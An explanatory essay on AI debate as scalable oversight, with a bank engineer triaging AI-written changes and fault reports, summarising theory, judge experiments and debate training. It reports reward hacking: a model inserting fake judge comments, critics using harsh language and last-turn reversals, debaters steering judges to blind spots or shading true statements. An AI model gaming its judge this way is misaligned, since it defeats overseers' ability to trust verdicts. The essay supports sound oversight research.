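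Li and colleagues' guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they apply to every question separately, rather than only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. But the new protocol doesn't help with a correct proof that needs all of its 100 steps, because the proof's sensitivity is 100 and Bob's objection would succeed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending such mathematical claims to a proof-checking program and saving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

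One way around the lower bound would be to use facts about the problem that a black box hides. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes Bob and has a single system prove its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the computation can tolerate errors in a small share of the rulings, or if the rulings follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgments are unlikely to follow such a pattern.

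### From one dispute to four hundred

All these guarantees depend on the judge settling the final claim correctly. If she wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of failing at least one of 190 runs. The bank would then have to count failures instead of treating a single one as proof of a lie.

Wrong verdicts do further harm if the debaters learn from them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier theory mostly covers how well debaters could play before a judge they already understand, not how they would learn to play well. They describe problems on which the best possible learner makes *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but a number that grows in proportion to *d* × *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong, so a few wrong verdicts can cause many more wrong answers.

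The theory also covers only one dispute at a time. The bank's engineer can use it to find which line of a change to check, but not to choose which of the morning's 400 changes to debate. If each change needed 190 rulings, she would have to make 76,000 a day. Even with only one 15-minute ruling per change, she would need 100 hours.

Bob's weights can't rank the 400 changes for her, because a weight measures how much a sub-claim matters to one conclusion, and the changes don't share a conclusion. The debaters also have no reason to help her choose. Bob is rewarded only for winning his own debate, so he will attack a change that misplaces a button as hard as another copy of him attacks one that sends a payment to the wrong account.

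## Do debates help real human and AI judges?

The theory assumes skilful debaters and a judge who settles the last claim correctly. To test debate with real judges, researchers have people or AI systems argue about questions with known answers and count how often the judge is right. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a lone adviser often has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy resembles the way many people already use AI, since they have to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

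### What a hidden text adds

In early experiments on reading comprehension, debate often failed to make judges more accurate, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Results improved in 2023, when Julian Michael and colleagues ran debates about stories hidden from the judge. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael explained that the debaters were experts compared with the judge because only they had read the full story, which was 5,000 to 8,000 words long. They could show the judge verified quotes from it. Judges decided 84% of the debates correctly and did worse under consultancy, often because the consultant obscured the evidence they needed.

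In Khan and colleagues' version with AI debaters, human judges got 88% of questions right. Debate also helped AI judges, though they were less accurate than people.

Debate can more easily help a judge who can't see the source text, because one well-chosen quote can settle the question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller than on tasks with a hidden text.

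Many researchers therefore think that hiding the story from the judge is a poor model of supervising a superhuman AI, whose advantage would be skill rather than access to a text. It may be a better model of triage, because changes that the bank's engineer has no time to read are effectively hidden from her. A debater who quotes the one line that matters saves her from searching for it. But when that line is hard to understand, the results without a hidden text are the better guide.

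### People and AI models as judges of the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and AI judges without hiding a text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and exascale computing. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each argued for a different statement in three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge could read the whole debate in a few minutes.

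The experiments involved 507 non-experts. They chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. About half started with a false belief about the technology in general, for example that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft.

Among people who judged a debate on their own, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

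The 16-point rise probably overstates what debate did. The debate group started well below 50%, and people who ignored the debate and guessed again would, on average, have scored closer to 50%. The two groups also ended only nine points apart, and chance could explain that gap because each group, judging by the percentages, had fewer than 100 people. But two more groups read a debate and then discussed it with others, and their accuracy had also risen after reading, before the discussion, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither rise was statistically significant by itself. The average gain across all three groups was about ten points, which seems a fairer estimate.

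A verdict that is right 57.6% of the time is weak evidence. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, its likelihood ratio is 57.6 divided by 42.4, or about 1.4, compared with more than 5 in the 2023 experiment with hidden stories.

Combining several people's verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote within groups of individual answers, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave confident people's votes more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges. Letting people discuss the debate first added nothing. Individual judgments made with at least 85% confidence were also more accurate, with three quarters correct compared with 61% of all judgments, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

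The table shows how AI judges did on the same questions when Carro and colleagues gave them no false beliefs to start with.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

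Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, was no more accurate than chance after reading the debates. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

In other runs, Carro and colleagues told AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief, as the human participants did. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and of GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, but had no clear effect on the other three commercial models. The instructions may have confused the judges, who were told both to stick to their assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons.

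Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The AI judges' training data probably included most of these facts, so a debate could add little and might persuade them to drop a correct answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about questions that are new to the judge, where an overseer most needs help. People gained more from the debates, but the results don't show that they are better judges than the models. After the debates, every commercial model in the table was still right at least 79% of the time, while people judging alone were right 58% of the time.

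An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), found that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 and climate change by 4% to 10% compared with consultancy. AI judges with human-like personas also did better than people. They were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

### When a critic is worth hearing

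The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had to defend whichever statement they were given. But in practice, an AI system usually chooses its own answer, and a second system can then say whether it agrees. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this arrangement on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic (another copy of the same model) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

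Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores poorly even if most solutions are correct. The gains in the table are in macro-F1 points out of 100, not accuracy. The last two columns come from a review of correct verdicts and show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself.

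| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
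| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings but made no clear difference in the last two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B shrank to 7.3 points, so the gains range from roughly 7 to 16 points.

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the successes and the failures. In the successes, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Both conditions failed together in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. Five pairings is also a small sample to generalise from.

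Still, the rule makes sense, and a bank could test it before relying on a critic. The bank would take some changes it already knew to be safe or unsafe and compare how well the critic and the judge each sorted them on their own. It would then read some of the judge's explanations to see whether the judge had checked the criticism.

Where the critic helped, judges endorsed incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. When Elasky and colleagues tested a second consultant arguing for its own solution on code, it did not help as much as the critic, which suggests that the benefit came from the criticism and not from the extra text.

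In every pairing, the critic and the judge came from the same developer. A reader of *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?*, a post about the research, pointed out that such a critic might miss the same errors as the judge.

### How much of a debate the judge needs to read

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening message. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches. The researchers extended the work to mathematics in *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* and again found no benefit from rebuttals.

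Suppose the engineer needs 20 minutes to read the case for a change and five minutes to read each speech after it. A debate with four such speeches takes her 40 minutes, so she can judge ten changes in 400 minutes. If she reads a single critique instead of the four speeches, each change takes 25 minutes and she can judge 16 in the same time.

That arithmetic leaves out the time she must spend checking the criticism. The judges that only summarised the criticism gained nothing from it. If the criticism is that a payment posts twice when the network drops, she should use some of the time she saved to test that case.

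One critique isn't always enough. Judges in the 2023 experiment did better with extra rounds, probably because each round revealed more of a story they couldn't read. Cross-examination, in which Bob names a single faulty step, is the theoretical version of one critique. It works when the judge can settle that step on her own. If she can't tell whether the criticism is fair, she may need to hear the reply.

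### Training systems by debate

The studies described so far only measured the judge's verdicts. But the original proposal was to use those verdicts as rewards, so that AI systems learn to give answers that survive criticism. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to debate could make the judge more accurate, though the questions were about texts hidden from the judge.

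The danger is reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class using verdicts from a weaker, fixed model. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure reward hacking.

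When the model, Alice, argued alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised Alice's solution. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes for her, and Bob's was the rest. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she argued alone and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two results. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. That matters more than the two-point increase when nobody has an answer key to show when to stop training.

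These results depended on limiting how much Bob could write. Without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because their length swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, Bob used capital letters and bold type and quibbled over the wording of problems. One version of the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction, and late in training Bob rarely conceded.

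Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. A reply from Alice made this judge's verdicts more reliable, though it had made no difference with the normal judge. So the advice to stop after one critique may be wrong for a judge who can't check much for herself.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, got a more troubling result with smaller models. With a weak judge, the proposer's solutions improved more under debate than under consultancy, but the judge also rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it agreed with the proposer and then turned against the solution in the final speech, when the proposer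 could no longer reply.

The solutions could improve while the verdicts got worse because training can work even with an inaccurate judge. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, the proposer still does better by being correct. But those verdicts would be far too inaccurate for triage, since an engineer who relied on them would discard 70% of the correct solutions. Wells and colleagues present the results as an early illustration because they ran each version only once and put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy ones.

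This difference also affects reading time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about their experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that once training is over, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the debate. People would write the rules and audit a sample of results without reading the debate behind each answer. Bob can even lie, as long as Alice learns to give sound answers. But his lies could mislead an engineer who reads his critiques to decide what to approve.

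A critic may also give some protection against authors who generate many versions and submit the best. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, had a model write up to 20 answers to each of ten coding questions and kept those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, the selected answers did better with the judge but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, though ten questions is a very small sample.

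Debate may not work for the reasons its inventors gave. *Quantilized Debate and Consultancy in Image Environments* repeated the 2018 experiment in which programs show a judge a few pixels of a picture. Debate held up better than consultancy as the programs grew more capable, but it barely beat combining the judge's own guesses from random sets of pixels. When the experimenters kept training the judge on the arguments it was receiving, consultancy did about as well as debate.

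The adversarial format may be part of the problem, since a critic whose only aim is to win has no reason to be fair. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* has the models work together to reduce their dispute to a few simple points that a weak judge can check. This should make the exchange less combative, but it seems risky if both models have an incentive to hide the same flaw.

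### Steering the judge towards her blind spots

Asking a judge the same question twice doesn't correct her systematic mistakes, and a debater can learn where she makes them. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

Suppose the bank's engineer is right about 99% of ordinary questions but always misjudges how currencies round. If rounding comes up in only one question in 200, her record looks excellent. But a dishonest debater who has learned of this weakness will make every dispute end in a question about rounding.

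Confirmation bias, the psychological tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, might create such blind spots. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. A debater could exploit confirmation bias by arguing that a change is safe because it resembles one the engineer approved last week.

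Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a partial remedy that doesn't require anyone to know where the judge's errors are. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false, and Bob may overrule some of the judge's answers:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions.
2. The rule may mark only a small share of all questions, say 1%.
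3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob can replace her answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold even if the judge were wrong about any 1% of questions. Like the stability requirement in prover-estimator debate, this rules out arguments that depend on a single fragile step.

The main difficulty is deciding what the 1% is a share of. If it is a share of the questions people ordinarily ask, the debaters might end up debating only unusual questions that make up less than 1% of them. The judge could then be wrong about everything in the debate without breaking the assumption that she rarely errs, and Bob could overrule her every time, so an honest Alice would never win. If it is a share of the questions that debates actually produce, the assumption is harder to believe, because debaters have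 a reason to look for questions she gets wrong.

In the comments on the UK AI Security Institute's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions with no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could check some of the judge's answers. Alternatively, a developer could raise Bob's allowance until honest work became too difficult, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets the limit by what is practical rather than what is safe.

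### Juries and shared bias

Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury of people. As with panels of AI judges, this works only if the jurors' mistakes are fairly independent. If each of seven jurors independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 87% of the time. But if a common prejudice gives each juror only a 30% chance of being right on some question, the majority is right just 13% of the time. A debater who wanted to exploit that prejudice would therefore prefer a jury to a single judge.

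Voting by human juries gave the best results in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but nobody there was trying to exploit the jurors. AI jurors make the correlated errors described earlier, especially when they are copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 in the errors of such copies, so seven of them are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent jurors.

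Discussion among AI judges can also make them less accurate. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was the only one with the correct answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with a wrong answer switched to the correct one only 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. Laddha and colleagues similarly found that small models discussing a question never did better than the strongest of them judging alone.

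Panels that mixed different models were the exception. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues also gave those judges different personas, so either the personas or the mix of models could explain the improvement. The bank would do best to collect jurors' votes before they talk, and to choose jurors who tend to make different mistakes.

### True statements that mislead

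Even if every statement in a debate is true and the judge reaches the right verdict, the debater still chooses which true statements to make, in what order and with what emphasis. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that an AI system could use this freedom to pursue another aim while still winning honestly.

For example, Alice might defend a safe change to the bank's payment code by accurately listing bugs that human programmers had introduced there. The engineer would be right to approve the change. But after 200 debates like this, the engineer might conclude that people shouldn't review payment code at all, even though none of the debates was about that.

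Holland and colleagues worked out how much unrelated information a debater can convey in one formal version of debate. Alice reports a long series of probabilities, and Bob can challenge any he thinks are wrong. The judge has to allow small discrepancies because she can only estimate the true values from samples. Alice can therefore shift each report slightly up or down to convey the unrelated information without affecting her chance of winning.

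The information conveyed in each round grows with the square of the shading, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If Alice shades her reports a tenth as much, each round conveys only a hundredth as much, but 100 times as many rounds can make up the difference. Longer debates therefore let her convey more through shading, even when each report is close enough to pass.

The proposed defence is to have Bob compare Alice's reports over many rounds and look for a consistent lean in one direction. This gives Alice less room to slant her reports but gives the judge more to check. It works only where the lean shows up in numbers. In an ordinary written debate, Bob would need to point out what Alice had left out, and the judge would have to reward him for it even when it didn't change the verdict.

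The calculation measures what a transcript could convey, not whether readers would be misled. But that problem does occur in consultancy, where many of the judges' mistakes came from evidence that the consultant had obscured. In a debate, a critic can point out such evidence, which helps the critic win if it affects the verdict. When the evidence affects only what the engineer will believe next month, neither debater gains by mentioning it.

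## How should an overseer divide a fixed amount of reading time?

A good critic can help the bank's engineer get through each argument faster, but the engineer still has to decide which argument to open next and when to stop. Suppose the bank also asks its AI systems to look for and report faults in its existing payment software. Each report argues that a particular fault exists, and most are wrong.

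### Whether to open one more

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined Pandora in front of some closed boxes. Each holds a prize of unknown size and costs something to open. She opens them one at a time, stops when she likes and keeps only the best prize. Weitzman proved that a single number for each box, its reservation value *z*, tells her what to do. It solves

cost = E[max(value − *z*, 0)],

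where E means the average over everything the box might contain. If Pandora already held a prize worth *z*, she would gain nothing on average by opening the box. She should open boxes in order from the highest *z* to the lowest, and stop once she holds a prize worth more than the *z* of every box still closed.

Suppose reading a report takes 1 unit of time and finding a real fault is worth 100 units. If a report has a 5% chance of being right, then 1 = 0.05 × (100 − *z*), so *z* is 80 and the report is well worth opening. If the chance is 0.5%, reading the report gains only 0.5 units on average, which is 0.5 less than it takes, and *z* is −0.5. The engineer should leave that report closed even if she has found nothing else. The break-even chance is the reading time divided by the value of a real fault, here 1%.

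The rule favours reports with a small chance of revealing a serious fault. Suppose one report has a 50% chance of revealing a fault worth 10, and another has a 5% chance of revealing one worth 100. Both are worth 5 on average, but their reservation values are 8 and 80. If the engineer needs only one fault, she should start with the second report, because finding its fault would let her skip the first. This order raises her average gain only slightly, from 7.75 to 7.80.

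Weitzman's rule suits an engineer looking for the cause of last night's outage, since one right answer ends the search, but not one who wants to find every fault. In that case all the prizes count, and *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) says the model leaves this case out. The rule can also fail if she can open only a fixed number of boxes, as Weitzman pointed out. When every fault counts and her hours are fixed, she does better to rank reports by the chance of a fault times its value, divided by reading time, which puts the two reports above in a tie.

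Under either rule, higher stakes justify reading a less likely argument. Suppose the bank is about to switch to a new payment system, and the engineer receives a report that the new system loses transfers. If the bank can switch back, the warning might be worth 100, and the engineer should read it if it has more than a 1% chance of being right. If the bank will destroy the old records during the switch, the same warning might be worth 10,000, and a chance above 0.01% is enough.

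But the engineer shouldn't take the stakes from the report. Otherwise any AI system could get its report read by predicting a catastrophe. In an extreme version of this problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. The bank can avoid this by setting the stakes itself, based on which software a report concerns and whether anyone can undo the decision.

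### When reading makes the judge worse

When Pandora opens a box, she sees exactly what is inside. When the engineer reads a report, she only learns whether it convinces her.

Suppose 5% of reports are right, and right ones convince the overseer 90% of the time. Acting on a right report gains 100. Acting on a wrong one loses 10, because she changes code that already worked. If wrong reports convince her 30% of the time, reading a report and acting on her verdict gains 4.5 on average, loses 2.85 and takes time worth 1, for a net gain of 0.65. If wrong reports convince her 80% of the time, the average loss grows to 7.6, and she would be 4.1 better off not reading the report.

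She could also read the report and then refuse to act on it, but then she might as well have skipped it. Scott Alexander defends skipping in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, Alexander writes, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and he should stick with what he believed before. He now accepts the professors' view of ancient history and declines to hear clever arguments against it.

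He realized he was gullible when he read several other cranks. Each seemed to have practically proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another, so he knew that some of the arguments that had convinced him were false. An overseer can measure her own gullibility in a similar way. She has an AI system write arguments for both sides of 20 yes-or-no questions and reads the 40 arguments separately, in random order. If both sides convince her on 14 of the questions, then at least 14 of the 20 arguments for false conclusions, or 70%, have convinced her. She doesn't need to know any of the answers. The first section described this rate as the most important and the hardest to learn.

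Alexander acknowledges that declining to engage has a drawback. He says people who never learned this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. He can defer on ancient history because thousands of specialists keep examining it. But if the bank's engineer ignores every surprising report about the payment software, there may be nobody else to notice that one was right.

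Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and an overseer could limit it further. Even if she refuses to let an argument persuade her, she can have a program test its predictions. She has much more reason to skip a report that makes no testable predictions and is in a field where her false-conviction rate is 70%.

### True evidence, carefully chosen

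An argument can also mislead even when everything in it is true. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less than another over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but a sensible buyer would wonder which charts he left out.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested how well people allow for the selection of the evidence they are shown. They had 414 students play a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. Each urn held balls marked A, B, C or D, and 45% of the balls were As in the red urn but only 10% in the yellow one. One player saw the urn's colour, drew some balls and chose up to three (one in other sessions) to show a second player, who then stated the probability that the urn was red. The first player earned more when that probability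 was higher, and so had a reason to show As. The players couldn't fake a ball, and both knew how many the first player had drawn.

The table shows what three As should mean, given the contents of the urns, if the first player always shows the three best balls.

| Balls drawn | Chance of having three As to show, red urn | Chance, yellow urn | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% | 91 |
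| 10 | 90% | 7% | 13 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 |

The same three As are strong evidence when the player had only three balls but almost no evidence when the player had 50. In the experiment, the correlation between the urn's colour and the second player's answer was 0.59 with three balls and 0.62 with ten, but only 0.15 with 50.

The students became more sceptical as the pool grew, but not sceptical enough. When the first player could show only one ball and showed an A, the average answer fell from 82% with one ball drawn to 64% with 50. If everyone had shown their best ball, the right answer with 50 balls would have been about 50%. Some first players held back from misleading others. When they could show three of 50 balls, 17% belonged to a group that usually showed the best balls only when the urn was red. An AI system trained to convince might not hold back, so the evidence it chose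 could be closer to worthless than the students' was.

AI can produce a very large pool of evidence to select from. For example, a system can run 10,000 tests overnight and report three that support its claim. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) found that having more data helps the person presenting it, regardless of what can be learned from it, so people may collect too much data in order to persuade, especially when data is cheap.

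Asking for a little more evidence may not help. Raising the limit from one ball to three lifted the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when players had ten balls, but made no significant difference when they had 50. Because the bank owns the computers, it can do better by logging every test a system runs and having a program either pick which results the engineer sees or report what share of all the tests passed.

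In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that a decision-maker may not need competing advisers if she is well informed and understands what they want, since she can draw the right conclusion from what an adviser leaves out. If she lacks this knowledge, competition alone is generally not enough, but it can make up for her ignorance when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. This is a reason to prefer an opponent, as in debate, to a second adviser whose interests differ only slightly from the first's.

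### Counting one argument once

An author who can't choose among 10,000 tests can still submit 10,000 versions of the argument. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 fault reports reword one claim about currency rounding. A random sample of 100 would contain about 60 of them, and a ranking might put hundreds of them at the top. If the engineer groups these reports and gives the group one place in the queue, the author gains nothing from submitting the other 5,999.

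It is safer to ignore the size of such a group when ranking it. Weitzman's rule can't settle the question, because it assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, Pandora should open a box sooner if its contents are closely related to those of many others. That would favor reading the rounding claim early, since doing so would settle 6,000 reports at once. But the engineer was never going to read all 6,000, so she would save little time, and an author who knew that big groups came first would write more copies.

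A large number of reports is also poor evidence that a claim is true when they all come from copies of one model. If systems from different developers found the fault by different methods, that would be stronger evidence, and the engineer might reasonably move the group up the reading order.

If the bank groups arguments by wording, an author can avoid being grouped by paraphrasing, and if it groups them only by conclusion, a sound argument can end up among bad ones. For fault reports, the bank could group two together when they name the same line of code and the same input that triggers the failure. The bank also has to decide which version in a group to read. Picking the one with the highest AI score rewards the author for making many attempts, so the author should have to nominate a version before seeing any scores.

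### Finding out what the filter discards

An overseer sees the bad arguments that her filter lets through, but not the good ones it rejects. She can check for good ones by reading a random sample of the rejected arguments. If she reads 300 and none are sound, she can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all the rejected arguments are sound.

Even 1% can be a large loss. If the filter rejected 9,000 arguments, 1% would be 90 sound ones, more than the 50 that existed among 10,000 in the first section's larger example. If a filter had rejected all 50, a sample of 300 would still have a 19% chance of containing none of them. To be 95% confident that the filter had lost fewer than ten, the overseer would need to read about 2,300 of the 9,000 without finding a sound one.

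Planting sound arguments in the queue takes less reading time than a random audit, because the engineer doesn't have to read the planted ones. If the bank adds 100 reports of faults it has already confirmed and the filter rejects 20, the filter is probably rejecting between 13% and 29% of reports like those. But the planted reports may be more conventional than the surprising ones she most wants to protect, and only a random audit can find something she didn't think to plant. The audit, however, works only if she recognises a sound argument when she reads it.

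Another way to find mistakes is to let authors point them out in appeals. In *Factors Associated With Outcomes of Appeals of Manuscripts Initially Rejected*, Stanbrook, Charlebois and colleagues studied 18 years of appeals at the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, where they work.

| Research papers, 2007 to 2024 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Rejected | 13,419 |
| Appealed | 616 |
| Appeal granted | 214 |
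| Published after appeal | 58 |

About one appeal in three reopened a decision and one in eleven led to publication. Appeals reversed only 0.4% of all rejections, even though the journal tells authors in its rejection letters that they can appeal. The editors may have made few mistakes, or most authors with good papers may have gone elsewhere, and the figures don't show which.

Authors outside Canada also had 62% lower odds of winning an appeal, and the odds varied with the editor who decided it. When a rejection letter contained something positive, the odds of winning an appeal and of eventual publication were both higher. An encouraging letter may therefore mean that the editor was unsure. An AI filter could record that uncertainty directly, as a score close to the threshold.

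Other journals publish little to compare with this. *An appealing prospect?* (Dambha‐Miller and Jones, 2017) asked 20 biomedical editorial teams about appeals and got limited information on numbers or success rates, and little sign of established policies. According to *Behind the scenes at The Plant Cell*, the people at that plant-biology journal who discussed the original rejection typically discuss the appeal too, and they change their minds in a minority of cases. An overseer should give appeals to someone new where she can.

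To keep AI systems from appealing every rejection, the bank could limit each team to a few appeals a month, not count appeals that succeed, and require each appeal to include new evidence that a program can check.

### Drawing lots

Some research funders now choose proposals partly by lottery. Experts usually remove those that aren't good enough first, and the funder then draws winners from the rest. This makes sense when reviewers can recognise poor work but can't reliably rank what remains, which is roughly what the NeurIPS experiments found.

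The Austrian Science Fund has used a lottery since 2019 in awarding small grants for risky research. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that the lottery made awards depend less on applicants' citation counts. The results varied more than those of ordinary grants, and about a quarter of the winners said they had missed their original aims. The programme also hides applicants' names and seeks out risky ideas, so the lottery may not have caused the greater variation.

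In the UK, the proportion of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17% under a similar lottery, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). But their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so most of the change seems to come from who applied. The Academy welcomed a rise of about 70% in total applications, but an overseer who uses a lottery risks attracting more submissions to read. The Academy's experts also still had to assess every application before the draw, and about 60% passed that assessment.

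A German foundation held a lottery before peer review. Applicants sent at most 1,500 characters, and only the 500 drawn wrote full proposals for review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, by Luebber, Krach and colleagues, estimated that the change cut the cost of the process by 68%, counting applicants' time, and the number of funded projects by women rose by 23%, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025). Krach conceded that drawing 500 from 5,000 might miss some great ideas. Luebber replied that there is hardly any data showing that another system would miss fewer.

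That answer is fair for a funder with many good applicants. It fails when sound arguments are rare, because a lottery keeps sound and unsound ones in the same proportion on average. If 50 of 10,000 reports are sound, drawing 100 would yield, on average, half a sound report. An overseer should draw lots only among arguments that her other checks can't separate, and give each group of similar arguments a single ticket. None of these funders measured whether the winning proposals were sound, so the case for lotteries rests on fairness, cost and variety.

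### From 10,000 arguments to 100 readings

These methods can work together. The example below is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has tested the arrangement as a whole.

Suppose the bank's AI systems submit 10,000 fault reports a day, which together describe 50 real faults. The engineer now has nine colleagues, and together they can read 100 reports.

1. A program groups reports of the same fault, which leaves 2,000 groups. It wrongly merges two real faults with false ones, so 48 of the groups are sound.
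2. A critic from a different developer names the worst flaw in each report, and an automatic test checks the objection wherever it can. Reports with a confirmed flaw drop out. This removes 80% of the unsound groups and 10% of the sound ones, leaving 433 groups, 43 of them sound.
3. An AI judge ranks the 433 without seeing which system or team wrote them. The bank adjusts the ranking for the stakes, which it has set itself.
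4. The engineers read the top 70. They also read ten drawn at random from the other 363, ten drawn at random from those the critic removed, and ten appeals.

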